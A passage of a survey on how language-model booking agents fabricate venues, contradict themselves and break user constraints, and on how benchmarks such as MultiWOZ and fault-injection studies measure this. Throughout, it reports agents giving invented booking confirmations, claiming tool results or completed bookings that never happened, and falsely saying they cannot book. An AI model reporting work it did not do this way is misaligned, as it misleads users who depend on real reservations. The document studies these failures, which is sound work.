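# Hallucinated and constraint-violating bookings by language-model dialogue agents: kinds of failure and how they are measured

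## How a booking agent works and what its answers can be checked against

In task-oriented dialogue, a computer system helps a person reach a definite goal, such as reserving a hotel room, finding a restaurant or changing a flight. Unlike open-ended chat, it has an outcome outside the conversation, such as whether the person gets a room for the right nights in an acceptable hotel. Engineers built such systems for flight reservations and bus timetables long before large language models existed, but new systems commonly run on these models. Large language models are the programs behind today's chatbots, and they learn to produce text from huge amounts of it. Researchers call a system an agent when it acts as well as talks, for instance by searching a database or making a booking.

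Language models write fluently whether or not they have the facts, so the wording of an answer doesn't show whether it is correct. A booking agent may recommend a hotel that does not exist, contradict its own earlier statement about parking, reserve a room in a part of town the user ruled out, or give a reference number for a booking nobody made. To count such errors, a researcher has to compare the agent's answers with some other record. The available records depend on how the agent works and what the test's designers wrote down.

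### One request, from goal to booking

Take an invented case. A user wants a cheap hotel in the north of the city with free parking. The user also wants its phone number, a booking for two people for three nights from Friday (or two nights, if three are impossible), and the reference number. The agent can search a table of four hotels:

| Name | Area | Price range | Free parking | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
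| Alder House | north | cheap | yes | 01632 960001 |
| Birch Lodge | north | cheap | no | 01632 960002 |
| Cedar Hotel | north | moderate | yes | 01632 960003 |
| Dale Inn | south | cheap | yes | 01632 960004 |

Only Alder House meets every condition. Each of the others fails exactly one: Birch Lodge has no parking, Cedar Hotel costs too much, and Dale Inn is in the south.

The columns are slots, which are named fields with values. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) separates informable slots, which let a user narrow the search (area, price range), from requestable slots, which a user can ask about once the system has suggested a venue (phone number). Booking slots, such as the number of people, the day and the number of nights, describe the reservation rather than the hotel, so the table has no column for them. The ontology is the list of all slots with the values each may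 take. Real users sometimes ask for values outside it. One user in the MultiWOZ recordings asked for a room at about $100 a night, when the only price values available were cheap, moderate and expensive.

The user's wishes, written out as above, are called the user goal. In a test, the person or program playing the user reads the goal, but the agent sees only the conversation. The agent has to build a dialogue state from the conversation, which is its record of the slot values the user has set so far.

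Suppose the user asks for a cheap place to stay in the north. The state becomes `area = north, price range = cheap`, and a query with those values returns Alder House and Birch Lodge. The agent asks whether the user wants parking, and the user says yes. The agent adds `parking = yes` to the state, runs a new query that returns only Alder House, and offers it to the user. The user asks for the phone number and a room for two people for three nights from Friday. The agent copies the number from the Alder House row, adds the booking values to the state and sends a booking request. The request returns either a reference number or a refusal. Until one of them arrives, the agent has no grounds for telling the user anything about a reservation.

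Errors can enter at every step. If the state loses the parking condition, the agent may offer Birch Lodge even though the query and the reply are both correct. An error in the reply can give the user a false phone number even when the query was correct. Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) argue in *MultiWOZ 2.4* that the system should keep tracking what the user asked for even if no such venue exists, and then ask a clarifying question. If the agent instead substitutes a value the database can satisfy without telling the user, it loses its only record of the original request.

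### Pipelines, single models and tool calls

Older systems pass each turn through a chain of modules. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes one module that turns the conversation into a structured state, which determines the calls to the database. A policy module then picks the next action, such as offering a hotel or asking a question, and a generation module puts that action into words. This design is easy to inspect because every module's output is available. Its known weakness is that mistakes cascade from one module to the next, which *DarwinTOD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites as a reason for its own design.

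End-to-end systems replace the chain with a single model. In many of them, the model writes out the state as text, an ordinary program runs the query, and the same model writes the reply using the results. Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, built such a system from off-the-shelf models, with separate model calls each turn to detect the topic, update the state and reply.

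Hudeček and Dušek measured how much errors in the state reduce success. Without worked examples in its instructions, ChatGPT got the whole state right in 13% of turns on MultiWOZ, and 31% of its dialogues succeeded, meaning roughly that the user would have got a fitting venue and every requested fact. When ChatGPT was given the correct state, success rose to 47%. With a few examples in the instructions, supplying the correct state raised success from 44% to 68%. Current models are far stronger, but the comparison separates misunderstanding the user from mishandling what the database returned, which a single success figure combines.

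A tool-calling agent decides at each turn whether to write to the user or to call a tool, a function that ordinary software runs with the arguments the model supplies. *The Behavior Gap* (Baidya, Das and Gao, 2025) turned MultiWOZ into eight tools, four that search for hotels, restaurants, attractions and trains, and four that book hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis. The hotel request above would become a call to `FindHotels` and later one to `BookHotel`. *clem:todd* (Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) used a stricter format, with separate calls to question the user, query the database and validate a booking. Any malformed call ended the conversation.

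Such an agent does not have to write down a dialogue state, and if it doesn't, the arguments of its calls are the closest substitute. But the researcher gets a log of every call and every result. Some systems combine the designs. Kranti and colleagues tested two modular versions in which language models served as the modules. One ran the modules in a fixed order, and in the other another model chose the next step. In *Bridging Reasoning and Action* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), one language model infers the user's constraints and a second cross-examines it. Rules then map the remaining constraints onto database values, and a policy trained by trial and error chooses the action.

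### MultiWOZ

Much of the test material is older than the agents being tested. Zhang and colleagues report results on three versions of MultiWOZ, and Zhao and colleagues use MultiWOZ and a smaller collection called Frames.

Both collections come from the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a person plays the part of the computer. For MultiWOZ, Budzianowski and colleagues recruited 1,249 crowd workers. One worker played a visitor to Cambridge with a written goal, and another, the wizard, played a clerk at an information centre. After each of the visitor's messages, the wizard entered what the visitor wanted in a web form, which queried the database and listed the matching venues. The wizard then wrote a reply. The form entries also served as the annotated dialogue state.

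The resulting dataset has 10,438 conversations across seven domains: restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis, attractions, hospital and police. The first four include booking. About two thirds of the conversations (7,032) cover more than one domain, and these average 15.39 turns. A condition in one domain can therefore depend on another. In one sample goal, the user wants a moderately priced Australasian restaurant in the same area as the hotel. The goal also includes British food as a fallback, because the designers deliberately set some initial conditions that no venue could meet. In all 1,000 test conversations, the human pair completed the task.

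According to the University of Cambridge's data record, *Research data supporting "MultiWOZ"*, there are database files for restaurants, hotels and attractions in the Cambridge area and a train file with artificial connections, but only a list of slots and values for taxis. A hotel postcode given by an agent can therefore be checked against a database row, but there are no such rows for taxis.

The annotations needed a great deal of repair, and the repairs produced a family of versions:

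- **2.1.** Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019), in *MultiWOZ 2.1*, changed more than 32% of the state annotations, across 40% of the turns.
- **2.2.** Zang and colleagues then found state errors in a further 17.3% of utterances. In 3,128 turns the state held a value that nothing in the conversation so far supported, such as the name of a restaurant the wizard had yet to mention. They call these "hallucinated values", but the mistakes are human ones in the labels, not inventions by a model.
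- **2.3.** Han, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *MultiWOZ 2.3*, brought the states into line with the separate labels for dialogue acts (what each message does, such as informing or requesting) and marked which expressions refer back to earlier ones.
- **2.4.** Ye and colleagues went back to version 2.1 and corrected only its validation and test sets, which altered the state in 41% of turns.

These corrections showed that a good part of the apparent model error was error in the test annotations. A state tracker called SUMBT got the complete state right in 49.0% of test turns on version 2.1 and in 61.9% on version 2.4, which left the training annotations unchanged.

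More care will not remove all of the remaining doubt, because some requests are ambiguous. Ye and colleagues quote a user who remarks that the hotel "does not need to have internet though". This could mean that the user wants a hotel without internet or that they don't mind either way. An agent that offers a hotel with wifi has broken a condition on the first reading but has done nothing wrong on the second.

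The more serious gap is that the MultiWOZ database holds no information about availability, as Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) point out in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*. During collection, the designers sometimes told wizards to refuse a booking at a given time and accept one with new conditions, so the outcome came from an instruction, not the data. Eric and colleagues count 5,253 acts under the general booking label that report a reservation made and 1,313 that decline one, so about one in five of these acts is a refusal.

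An agent under test also can't tell from the hotel table whether Alder House has a room on Friday. Nekvinda and Dušek found that some systems took the booking outcome from the annotations of the original conversation, while others ignored it and behaved randomly. In one recorded conversation they print, the wizard reports a train booking for three people at 225.3 pounds, with the reference AS5SBC8P. The price agrees with the 75.10 pounds the wizard had already quoted for one ticket. The reference number matches nothing in the database, so a lookup could not distinguish it from one an agent had made up.

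### Frames

*FRAMES* (El Asri, Schulz and colleagues, 2017) presents conversations meant to show people shopping around. Over 20 days, 12 participants held 1,369 text conversations, averaging 15 turns, about holiday packages that combined a round-trip flight with a hotel. Users knew they were writing to a person, which is unusual in Wizard-of-Oz studies, where users typically believe they are writing to a machine.

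The tasks gave dates, a departure city, the size of the party and often a budget. Many required the user to compare cities. The designers chose the values so that a planned share of tasks had no solution in the database. A user with such a task either gave up or received one with looser constraints, such as a budget $200 higher. Wizards saw up to ten packages per search, cheapest first, and when nothing matched they sometimes saw suggestions that relaxed one condition.

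Frames is a harder test of memory than MultiWOZ. In ordinary state tracking a new value overwrites the old one, but El Asri and colleagues annotate each set of values as a separate frame, so that the user can go back to an earlier option. The files also keep the wizards' searches and the results alongside the messages. But the wizards' replies are a poor model of correct behaviour. The instructions confined wizards to what the database contained, but also encouraged them to reply now and then with something that belonged at another point in the conversation, because El Asri and colleagues wanted examples of bad behaviour and its effect on users. Later work does not always use the original annotations. Zhao and colleagues, for example, adopt a modified scheme that adds constraints between the parts of a trip, so two scores "on Frames" may not refer to the same task.

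### Tests in which a booking changes the database

Newer tests let the agent change the stored data, so a tester can look up whether a reservation exists. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with 300 flights, 500 customers and 2,000 existing reservations. The agent has seven tools that leave the data unchanged and six that write to it. A successful booking call changes the stored reservations through fixed code, so the same call from the same starting point always has the same effect.

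The agent also receives a policy, a document of rules about matters such as refunds and baggage. The software enforces some of these rules. For example, it returns an error if the payment method is not in the customer's profile. Other rules exist only as text. The agent has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for, and the booking tool accepts whatever number the agent enters, so a booking can go through even if it breaks the policy.

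According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), recent tests share a common structure of tools, a database, a policy and a set of tasks. Each task comes with a scenario for a simulated user, a starting state of the database, the behaviour expected of the agent and, in some cases, the expected sequence of tool calls.

### The four records

Across these designs, a researcher has four records to hold against an agent's answers.

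| Record | What it contains | A mismatch in the hotel example |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Venues and their attributes | The agent recommends "Elm Court", or gives a wrong phone number for Alder House |
| Earlier turns | Everything the user and the agent have already said | The agent states that Alder House has parking, and later that it has none |
| User goal | Conditions to satisfy, facts to obtain, bookings to make | The agent books Cedar Hotel, which is not cheap |
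| Log of actions | Queries and tool calls, with their results | The agent gives a reference number after the booking call returned a refusal |

Each failure is a mismatch with at least one of these records, and often with more than one. If the user asked for somewhere cheap, booking Cedar Hotel conflicts with both the earlier turns and the goal. If the user never mentioned price, it conflicts only with the goal, and whoever was playing the user may be at fault. In tests with a written policy, the booking must also follow the policy's rules. Customers of a commercial agent have no written goal, so what they wanted can be judged only from what they said in earlier turns.

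Some conditions appear in none of the records. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a trip in which hotel check-in has to follow the flight's arrival, a condition travellers rarely state. An agent could match every value the user stated and still book a Friday check-in with a flight that lands on Saturday, so the traveller would pay for a night they couldn't use.

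## The kinds of failure and how often they were counted

Zhao and colleagues sort errors into three classes. A hallucination is a made-up venue or attribute. An inconsistency is a contradiction, either within one reply or with an earlier turn. A constraint violation ignores a condition set by the user or the system. They illustrate each class with one exchange, and the last column below shows what the MultiWOZ database contains on the same point.

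| Class | The user wants | The agent answers | In the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A moderately priced restaurant in the centre | It suggests King's Garden Bistro, Italian, open from 8 am to 11 pm | No restaurant of that name, and no field for restaurant opening hours |
| Inconsistency | A cheap guesthouse in the north, and later a reminder of its price range | It offers Acorn Guest House as cheap and in the north, then calls it moderate and in the centre | Acorn is moderate and in the north |
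| Constraint violation | A booking at a vegetarian restaurant in the centre, open after 9 pm | It books The Garden and adds that it closes at 8:30 pm | No restaurant of that name, and no field for restaurant opening hours |

### The examples against the database

The Acorn exchange contains factual errors and a broken condition as well as a contradiction. Wizards in the recorded conversations, who took their answers from the database, call Acorn moderately priced and place it in the north. The agent's first offer therefore gave the wrong price and broke the user's condition that the place be cheap. Its later answer, which contradicts the first, gives the right price but the wrong area.

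Zhao and colleagues also print their system's answer after a second model has cross-examined the first. It describes Acorn as "still in the cheap price range" and in the north. This matches the agent's earlier statement, but the price is still wrong. A check that only compares turns with each other would pass the answer, and the user could end up with a room that costs more than they wanted to pay.

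The restaurant examples have a different problem, which is that an ordinary database query could have tested only one of the three conditions in the booking request, the area. The slots listed by Budzianowski and colleagues include opening hours only for attractions. Some restaurant records mention opening in a free-text introduction, but the one for Cotto, for instance, gives the days on which the restaurant serves dinner and no times. No record has "vegetarian" as its type of food, although many introductions mention vegetarian dishes.

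Any closing time the agent gives for a restaurant is therefore unsupported, including the 8:30 pm that makes The Garden a constraint violation. By the definitions above, this example is also a hallucination. The repaired version is one too, because the agent books "Taste of Cambridge", open until 10 pm, and the database has no restaurant of that name. The agent may have invented these venues, or Zhao and colleagues may have written the exchanges to illustrate the classes. They call the examples representative but don't say whether they are transcripts.

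### What the counts support

For the count itself, Zhao and colleagues sampled 200 user goals from MultiWOZ 2.1 and labelled the failures by hand. They found hallucinations in 23.5% of dialogues, inconsistencies in 22.0% and constraint violations in 17.0%. With one dialogue per goal, that is 47, 44 and 34 dialogues. (With cross-examination, the rates fell to 6.5%, 7.5% and 5.0%.)

With a sample of 200 dialogues, chance can shift the measured rates by several percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p among n dialogues is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For hallucinations, p is 0.235 and n is 200, so the margin is 0.059, or about six percentage points either way. The true rate for that agent on goals of this kind could plausibly be between 17.6% and 29.4%. For constraint violations, the range is 11.8% to 22.2%.

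Zhao and colleagues don't report how far the three classes overlap, so their percentages give only a range for the share of dialogues with at least one failure. If every dialogue with an inconsistency or a violation also had a hallucination, the total would be 47 dialogues, or 23.5%. If no dialogue had more than one kind of failure, it would be 47 + 44 + 34 = 125, or 62.5%. If the three kinds occurred independently, the share would be 1 − (0.765 × 0.78 × 0.83), or about 50%. I expect the real figure to be below 50%, since the Acorn exchange shows how easily one mistake can count in several classes, but no published data confirm this.

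The unknown overlap also affects how reliable the ranking is. Hallucinations occurred in 13 more dialogues than constraint violations, a difference of 6.5 percentage points. If no dialogue had both, the margin of error on that difference is about 8.8 points, and the order could be due to chance. If every dialogue with a violation also had a hallucination, the margin shrinks to about 3.4 points, and the difference is probably real. Hallucinations and inconsistencies differ by only three dialogues, which is too few to rank them in either case.

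The percentages count dialogues with at least one error, so a dialogue with one wrong postcode counts the same as one with five invented hotels. They don't measure the number of errors or the chance that a given reply is wrong. Longer conversations also give an agent more opportunities to fail.

Zhao and colleagues don't say which language model produced the 200 dialogues. They tested their system with three (Qwen2-7B, a compressed Qwen1.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini), all much less capable than the models of late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current agent would make these errors.

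They also do not give the number of annotators or how often the annotators agreed. In a separate test, they hid the agents' identities from the 30 people who chatted with them, but they do not mention doing so for this count. Agreement is hard to take for granted in this kind of work. When Budzianowski and colleagues first had crowd workers label dialogue acts in MultiWOZ, the workers reached a weighted kappa of 0.704 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), and many of the labels were still very poor. Kappa reached 0.884 only after a revised set of labels and two rounds of screening. Deciding whether a reply "ignores a constraint" seems at least as open to interpretation, and the six-point margin does not account for disagreement between annotators.

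### TRACER's four categories

Another way to sort failures is by how the conversation goes wrong. *TRACER* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) does this for a program that predicts whether a conversation will fail while it is still under way. The program reads the dialogue state after each turn and five numbers computed from it: how many slots keep changing, what share of the required slots has a value, how many conflicts have occurred, how fast new values arrive and how many domains have come up.

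Their four categories are:

- **Incomplete information:** the user and the system never pin down the details the task needs.
- **Contradiction or misalignment:** the two sides disagree about facts or conditions, which leads to corrections or repeated attempts at repair.
- **Unstable state:** slot values keep flipping without settling.
- **Task drift:** the conversation leaves the active task or mixes up domains.

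To check the categories, Nourbakhsh and colleagues had a program assign a main label to failed MultiWOZ conversations, then had humans annotate 15 from each of the four categories. The human label matched the program's in 56 of the 60 conversations, including all those the program had labeled contradiction or task drift. Of the conversations labeled incomplete information, the humans relabeled one as contradiction and one as task drift. They also relabeled two from unstable state to contradiction.

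The agreement is high, but the paper doesn't report how many people did the labelling or whether they could see the program's label first. It also says that the labels are not a gold standard. The sample includes 15 conversations from each category by design, so it can't show which kind of failure is most common.

A bigger difficulty is that these conversations come from MultiWOZ 2.4 and are between humans, with no language-model agent. Nourbakhsh and colleagues counted a conversation about a hotel, restaurant or train as successful only if it contained at least one confirmed booking. In the other domains, the final state had to satisfy the user's goal. Their precision, recall and accuracy figures imply that about a fifth of the test conversations failed by this rule, yet the human pairs completed the task in every test conversation. One likely reason is that Budzianowski and colleagues included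 a booking in only some of the users' goals, chosen at random. A conversation in which the user wanted only a restaurant's phone number, and got it, would count as a failure. Some of the 60 conversations may therefore contain no failure.

The signals have a similar weakness, because they can rise when the agent has done nothing wrong. The conflict count rises when a slot changes and the user's message is far in meaning from the old value. *TRACER* gives the example of a user who asked for the north and now prefers the south. Its example of a slot that keeps changing is a user who wants a cheap hotel, then an expensive one, then a cheap one again. In both examples the user has changed their mind, which MultiWOZ goals are designed to encourage.

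TRACER predicts failure moderately well. Using the annotated states, it ranked a failing partial conversation above a successful one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With states written by a language model, the figure fell to 62%. In one false alarm, the conversation went from restaurants to attractions and back before succeeding. In one miss, the conversation went smoothly from a hotel to an attraction to a taxi but still failed. Instability and drift are better read as warning signs than as failures themselves.

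### The classes and the four records

The table below applies both schemes to the records from the hotel example, in which the user wants a cheap hotel in the north with parking.

| Class | Scheme | Where the error shows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Zhao and colleagues | Database, or the log for a confirmation | The agent promises a 24-hour reception, for which the table has no column |
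| Inconsistency | Zhao and colleagues | Earlier turns, or the same reply | Alder House is cheap in one turn and moderate in another |
| Constraint violation | Zhao and colleagues | User goal, earlier turns or written policy | The agent books Dale Inn, in the south |
| Incomplete information | Nourbakhsh and colleagues | User goal, compared with the final state | Nobody settles the number of nights |
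| Contradiction | Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Earlier turns, and the database for disputed facts | The user has to correct "south" to "north" twice |
| Unstable state | Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Successive dialogue states | The price range goes from cheap to moderate and back |
| Task drift | Nourbakhsh and colleagues | User goal and earlier turns | The user asks about parking and the agent lists restaurants |

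Unstable state fits the four records badly, because it concerns the history of the agent's own notes, which a tool-calling agent may not keep.

The two schemes also use similar words for different things. If an agent offers a hotel that doesn't exist and the user accepts it, the agent has hallucinated, but none of the four *TRACER* categories clearly applies unless the user later objects or the booking falls through. A conversation that ends before anyone has settled the dates is incomplete, but the agent may have said nothing false and broken no condition.

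Some errors escape the three-way division altogether. Elizabeth, Veyret and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring ReAct Prompting for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, read through 50 simulated MultiWOZ conversations with an agent built on GPT-3.5, which alternated written reasoning with tool calls. The model is old, but the errors are useful test cases for any classification:

- Asked to book a table, the agent replied that it was not programmed to interact with the restaurant's booking system, although it had a tool for issuing booking references. The statement is false, but it concerns the agent's abilities, not a venue.
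- The agent sometimes issued a booking reference when the user was only asking about a place. This is a constraint violation only if a goal that mentions no booking amounts to a ban on making one.
- When a user left out the destination of a train journey, the agent searched anyway instead of asking. That resembles incomplete information in *TRACER* and has no counterpart among the three classes.

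In another of their cases, the search tool returned one result unless the agent asked for more, which it rarely did. When users wanted other options, the agent told them there was only one, though the database held several. A researcher reading only the log would see a single result and find the agent's claim reasonable, and would have to check the database to see that it was wrong.

Elizabeth and colleagues also use "hallucination" more broadly, to describe a query in which the agent wrote a slot called "time", which the train table doesn't have. The user never sees such a query and may still get a correct answer. A count that includes malformed queries will therefore differ from one that includes only false statements to the user, even if both are labeled "hallucination".

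A booking that the agent promises but never makes is even harder to classify. For example, an agent might have every detail it needs, say it will reserve Alder House, and end the conversation without calling the booking tool. Alder House exists and meets every condition, and the agent hasn't contradicted anything it said earlier. But the user has no room, and the only evidence of the error is that the log contains no booking call.

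## Invented venues, details and confirmations

An agent can invent a hotel or booking at several points between the user's request and its reply, and the log looks different in each case. If the agent promises a room at Alder House without calling the booking tool, the log contains no booking call. In other cases the log shows an empty result, a result from the wrong table, an error message, or a correct result that the reply ignores.

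### How an invented answer reaches the user

Sometimes the agent reports a tool's result when no tool has run. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, counted such replies from 13 mostly older models using simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The share ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. These are lower bounds, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

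Much of the fault lay in the surrounding software. The commercial models made no tool call in 469 runs, and in 462 of these the model had written both the call and the final answer in one stretch of text. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without sending the call. In the hotel example, the model would write a request to book Alder House, followed immediately by a made-up confirmation. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, made calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its native calling format, so the rates depend on the software as well as the model.

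Agents that operate a web browser can also report bookings they haven't verified. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked through a flight-booking site without taking the page snapshots it needed, then said it could see the reservation details. It added both flights to the user's calendar and reported that the booking was complete without verifying the confirmation.

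A missing booking call doesn't always come with a false claim, though. In "The Phantom Booking", an airline case in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a simulated customer agreed to a new flight in the same message that ended the conversation, so the agent had no turn left to book it.

A different problem arises when the search finds no match. *Exploring Hallucinations in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Narrow Domains* (Pan, Cadamuro and Groh, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants moderately priced Middle Eastern food in the east of Cambridge, where the database has no such restaurant. The correct action was to tell the user this and ask about another cuisine. ChatGPT, acting as the policy module, instead chose to recommend Middle Eastern food. That action doesn't name a restaurant, so the module that writes the reply would have to invent one or contradict its instructions.

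An agent can query the wrong table if it misreads what kind of thing the user wants. Another user in the same study asked for a taxi to the Cambridge Museum of Technology, and ChatGPT classified the request as one about attractions. A query based on that classification would return real museums to someone who needs a taxi. A timeout or server error returns no usable data, but the model may still write the kind of reply that usually follows a successful search.

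The hardest route to establish is a model replacing a correct tool result with something it memorised in training. *ToolFailBench* (2026) tests for this by comparing what models memorised with what a tool returned, and it labels ignoring a result separately from skipping the tool. MultiWOZ is open to the same problem because it is set in Cambridge, a real city whose venues a model may have memorised. Labruna, Brenna and colleagues (2024), in *Are you a Good Assistant?*, note that some restaurants their model offered may well exist there, although the database didn't list them.

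But memory is not the only explanation for a reply that departs from the data. In one of their conversations, the user asked for British food in the north, and the model offered a restaurant called Two Two with "a range of British dishes". The database lists it as French. The model may have recalled something about the restaurant or may simply have fitted the description to the request, and the log would look the same. (A scoring method that replaces names with placeholders would also hide an invented restaurant.)

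### The fault-injection study

A tester can cause a fault on purpose and measure how often the agent then invents something. Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan (2026) did this in *When the Database Fails*, using MultiWOZ 2.2 and the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD), which covers 20 domains, including flights and events. They paired only the first user message from each test conversation with one of four database conditions: a valid result, an empty result, a result from the wrong domain, or a timeout or server error. Each condition had 100 dialogues per dataset.

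Six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters wrote the replies: DeepSeek-R1, Gemma-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Qwen-2.5. Each worked under three prompts:

- **Naive**, the plain prompt, passed on the database response with no special instruction.
- **Inform** added an instruction not to hallucinate and to acknowledge failures honestly.
- **Guided-Retry** gave a procedure for each value of a status field in the database response. For a wrong-domain result, the model had to point out the apparent mismatch and ask the user to confirm. The prompt also banned invented venue names, booking references and confirmation details.

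The guided prompt depends on a status field that already identifies the fault. A live system that searched the restaurant table for a hotel would probably get an ordinary list of restaurants, marked as a success. Software that could label that result as wrong could also run the right query.

The study has four measures, all computed by programs that look for patterns or keywords in the reply:

- **Hallucination rate:** the share of replies to failed queries that contain a result absent from the database response.
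- **Appropriate action rate:** the share of replies that take the right step for the condition, such as offering to relax a constraint after an empty result or asking the user to retry after an error.
- **Commitment safety rate:** the share of replies to failed queries with no explicit false commitment, such as an invented booking reference.
- **User friction score:** min(2H + F + S, 3), averaged over replies. H, F and S each equal 1 if the reply contains a hallucination, a false commitment or a silent failure (no apology or acknowledgement), and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

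The table gives hallucination rates in per cent, averaged over the six models. The Inform figures for each fault come from the conference poster by Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues, which rounds them to whole numbers. The row of means is calculated from the three rows above it.

| | MultiWOZ, Naive | MultiWOZ, Inform | MultiWOZ, Guided | SGD, Naive | SGD, Inform | SGD, Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
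| Empty result | 34.3 | 28 | 26.3 | 23.0 | 13 | 18.0 |
| Wrong domain | 47.8 | 30 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 23 | 17.0 |
| Timeout or server error | 39.7 | 25 | 14.2 | 29.0 | 20 | 14.0 |
| Mean of the three faults | 40.6 | 27.7 | 20.4 | 27.7 | 18.7 | 16.3 |
| Published overall rate | 30.5 | 20.6 | 15.3 | 20.9 | 14.0 | 12.2 |

Wrong-domain results produced the most hallucinations under the Naive and Inform prompts, consistent with Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues' description of them as the hardest case. Under the guided prompt, however, empty results produced the most on both datasets. On SGD, the simple instruction to be honest worked better for empty results than the guided prompt. This matters because a system can return an empty result while working correctly, and some MultiWOZ goals are designed to produce one.

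### What the headline rate leaves out

The last two rows of the table should agree, because the study defines the hallucination rate over failed queries only and the three faults had equal numbers of dialogues. On MultiWOZ under the plain prompt, the rates for the three faults average (34.3 + 47.8 + 39.7) / 3 = 40.6%. The published 30.5% can be reproduced only by including the clean condition, where the rate was zero: (34.3 + 47.8 + 39.7 + 0) / 4 = 30.45%. Including it also lowers the guided prompt's average from 20.4% to 15.3%.

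The figures for single models confirm this. DeepSeek-R1's published hallucination rate under the plain prompt is 37.8%. No count out of 300 failed queries rounds to that rate, since 113 hallucinations would give 37.7% and 114 would give 38.0%. With 400 queries, 151 hallucinations give 37.75%, which rounds to 37.8%.

The main comparison still holds, since the guided prompt halves the MultiWOZ rate either way. But multiplying the published rates by four thirds gives a better estimate of how often these models invent something after a failure. Under the guided prompt, the published range of 6% to 37% across models becomes about 7% to 49%.

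Phi-3 is at the top of that range. On SGD, its rate rose from 32.2% under the plain prompt to 37.0% under the guided one, or from 43% to 49% of failed queries, so the longer instructions seem to have made this model worse.

A reply can take the appropriate action and still be counted as containing a hallucination. Under the guided prompt on MultiWOZ, 99.8% of Llama-3's 400 replies took the appropriate action and 16.2% contained a hallucination, so at least 64 must have counted as both. These replies may have apologised, offered to widen the search and then named a hotel that doesn't exist, but they could also have been harmless replies that happened to match a hallucination pattern.

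### False commitments, counted by a program and by people

The commitment safety rate is close to 100% for every model and prompt. On MultiWOZ it averages 99.6% for Naive, 99.5% for Inform and 99.9% for Guided-Retry. The plain-prompt percentages imply that the program flagged nine of the 1,800 replies to failed queries.

To check the measure, Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues had nine people rate 60 replies to failed queries. The majority found a false commitment in 4 of the 21 Naive replies (19%), 2 of the 19 Inform replies and none of the 20 Guided-Retry replies. Because there were only 21 Naive replies, the 95% confidence interval for their failure rate is wide, about 8% to 40%, but even the low end is far above the program's 0.5%.

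Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The program searches for booking-style language, while the raters also had to mark any specific result that the agent presented as true when the database had returned none. The program doesn't flag "Elm Court is a lovely cheap hotel in the north", which mentions no booking, but the sentence meets the raters' definition if Elm Court doesn't exist. A list of phrases that includes "your booking is confirmed" may also miss a paraphrase such as "you're all set for Friday", and a crude pattern for "booking reference" could flag an honest reply that there isn't one.

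Using only first messages probably also keeps the program's count low. Users typically open with a search, so the agent's reply rarely calls for a booking confirmation. The study leaves out later turns, where false confirmations would hurt a traveller most.

Guided-Retry ranks first on both the automatic measure and the human ratings, but the other two prompts swap places. Naive is slightly ahead of Inform on the automatic measure and clearly behind it in the human ratings. Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the rankings match and that the human ratings support the automatic measure. The automatic difference between Naive and Inform is too small to mean much, which is itself a problem for a measure meant to compare prompts. A direct test would compare the automatic result with the raters' judgment on each of the 60 replies, but the paper doesn't report one.

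The raters agreed well with each other (kappa 0.77), but their agreement doesn't validate a program that gives different answers from theirs. The 60 ratings are also too few to show which prompt is safer. If Naive and Guided-Retry were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 4 of 21 against 0 of 20 would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

The ratings also differ from the broader hallucination rate. When the database result was empty, the raters found no false commitments in 19 replies, while the pattern-based rate was between 13% and 34%, depending on prompt and dataset. The patterns may have flagged harmless replies, or the raters may have missed inventions. The raters didn't know which fault was behind each reply, and an invented hotel is hard to spot without seeing the database response.

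### Earlier counts for ChatGPT and Llama-3

Pan and colleagues measured each module of a pipeline separately. They gave ChatGPT 500 samples from MultiWOZ 2.1, 100 from each of five domains, and three people labelled each output. By majority vote, ChatGPT hallucinated in 6.0% of domain predictions, 17.0% of dialogue states, 28.8% of actions and 17.6% of replies. Pan and colleagues attribute the high rate for actions to the fact that an action has to agree with the instructions, the conversation, the state and the database result all at once.

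Their definition of "hallucination" covers any output unfaithful to its input, so it includes the taxi request classified as an attraction. Under the narrower definition used here, that misclassification is an error of understanding that may or may not lead to a false statement. Adding the rates also wouldn't show how often a user would receive a wrong answer, since one early mistake can cause several later ones.

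Labruna and colleagues removed the database query. They put 70 of the 110 restaurants in MultiWOZ directly into the instructions for Llama-3 8B, which played the assistant while a second copy played the user. GPT-4o then checked 656 assistant turns from 262 conversations for contradictions of the restaurant data and for details the data didn't contain. Only 26% of turns passed both checks, and fewer than 9% of conversations had no failing turn.

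Performance was worst when the original MultiWOZ instructions had led to no booking. Labruna and colleagues report that 0.5% of conversations in that group were fully correct, but the group has only 66 conversations, and their other totals imply that one of them (1.5%) was correct. They attribute the poor performance to the model offering restaurants from outside the table when nothing in it fitted, much like the empty-result replies in the fault-injection study.

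The overall figures are hard to interpret because the English-speaking assistant was instructed to give the user "a random reservation number". A strict grader would mark that number as unsupported, even though the model was following its instructions.

### Newer models

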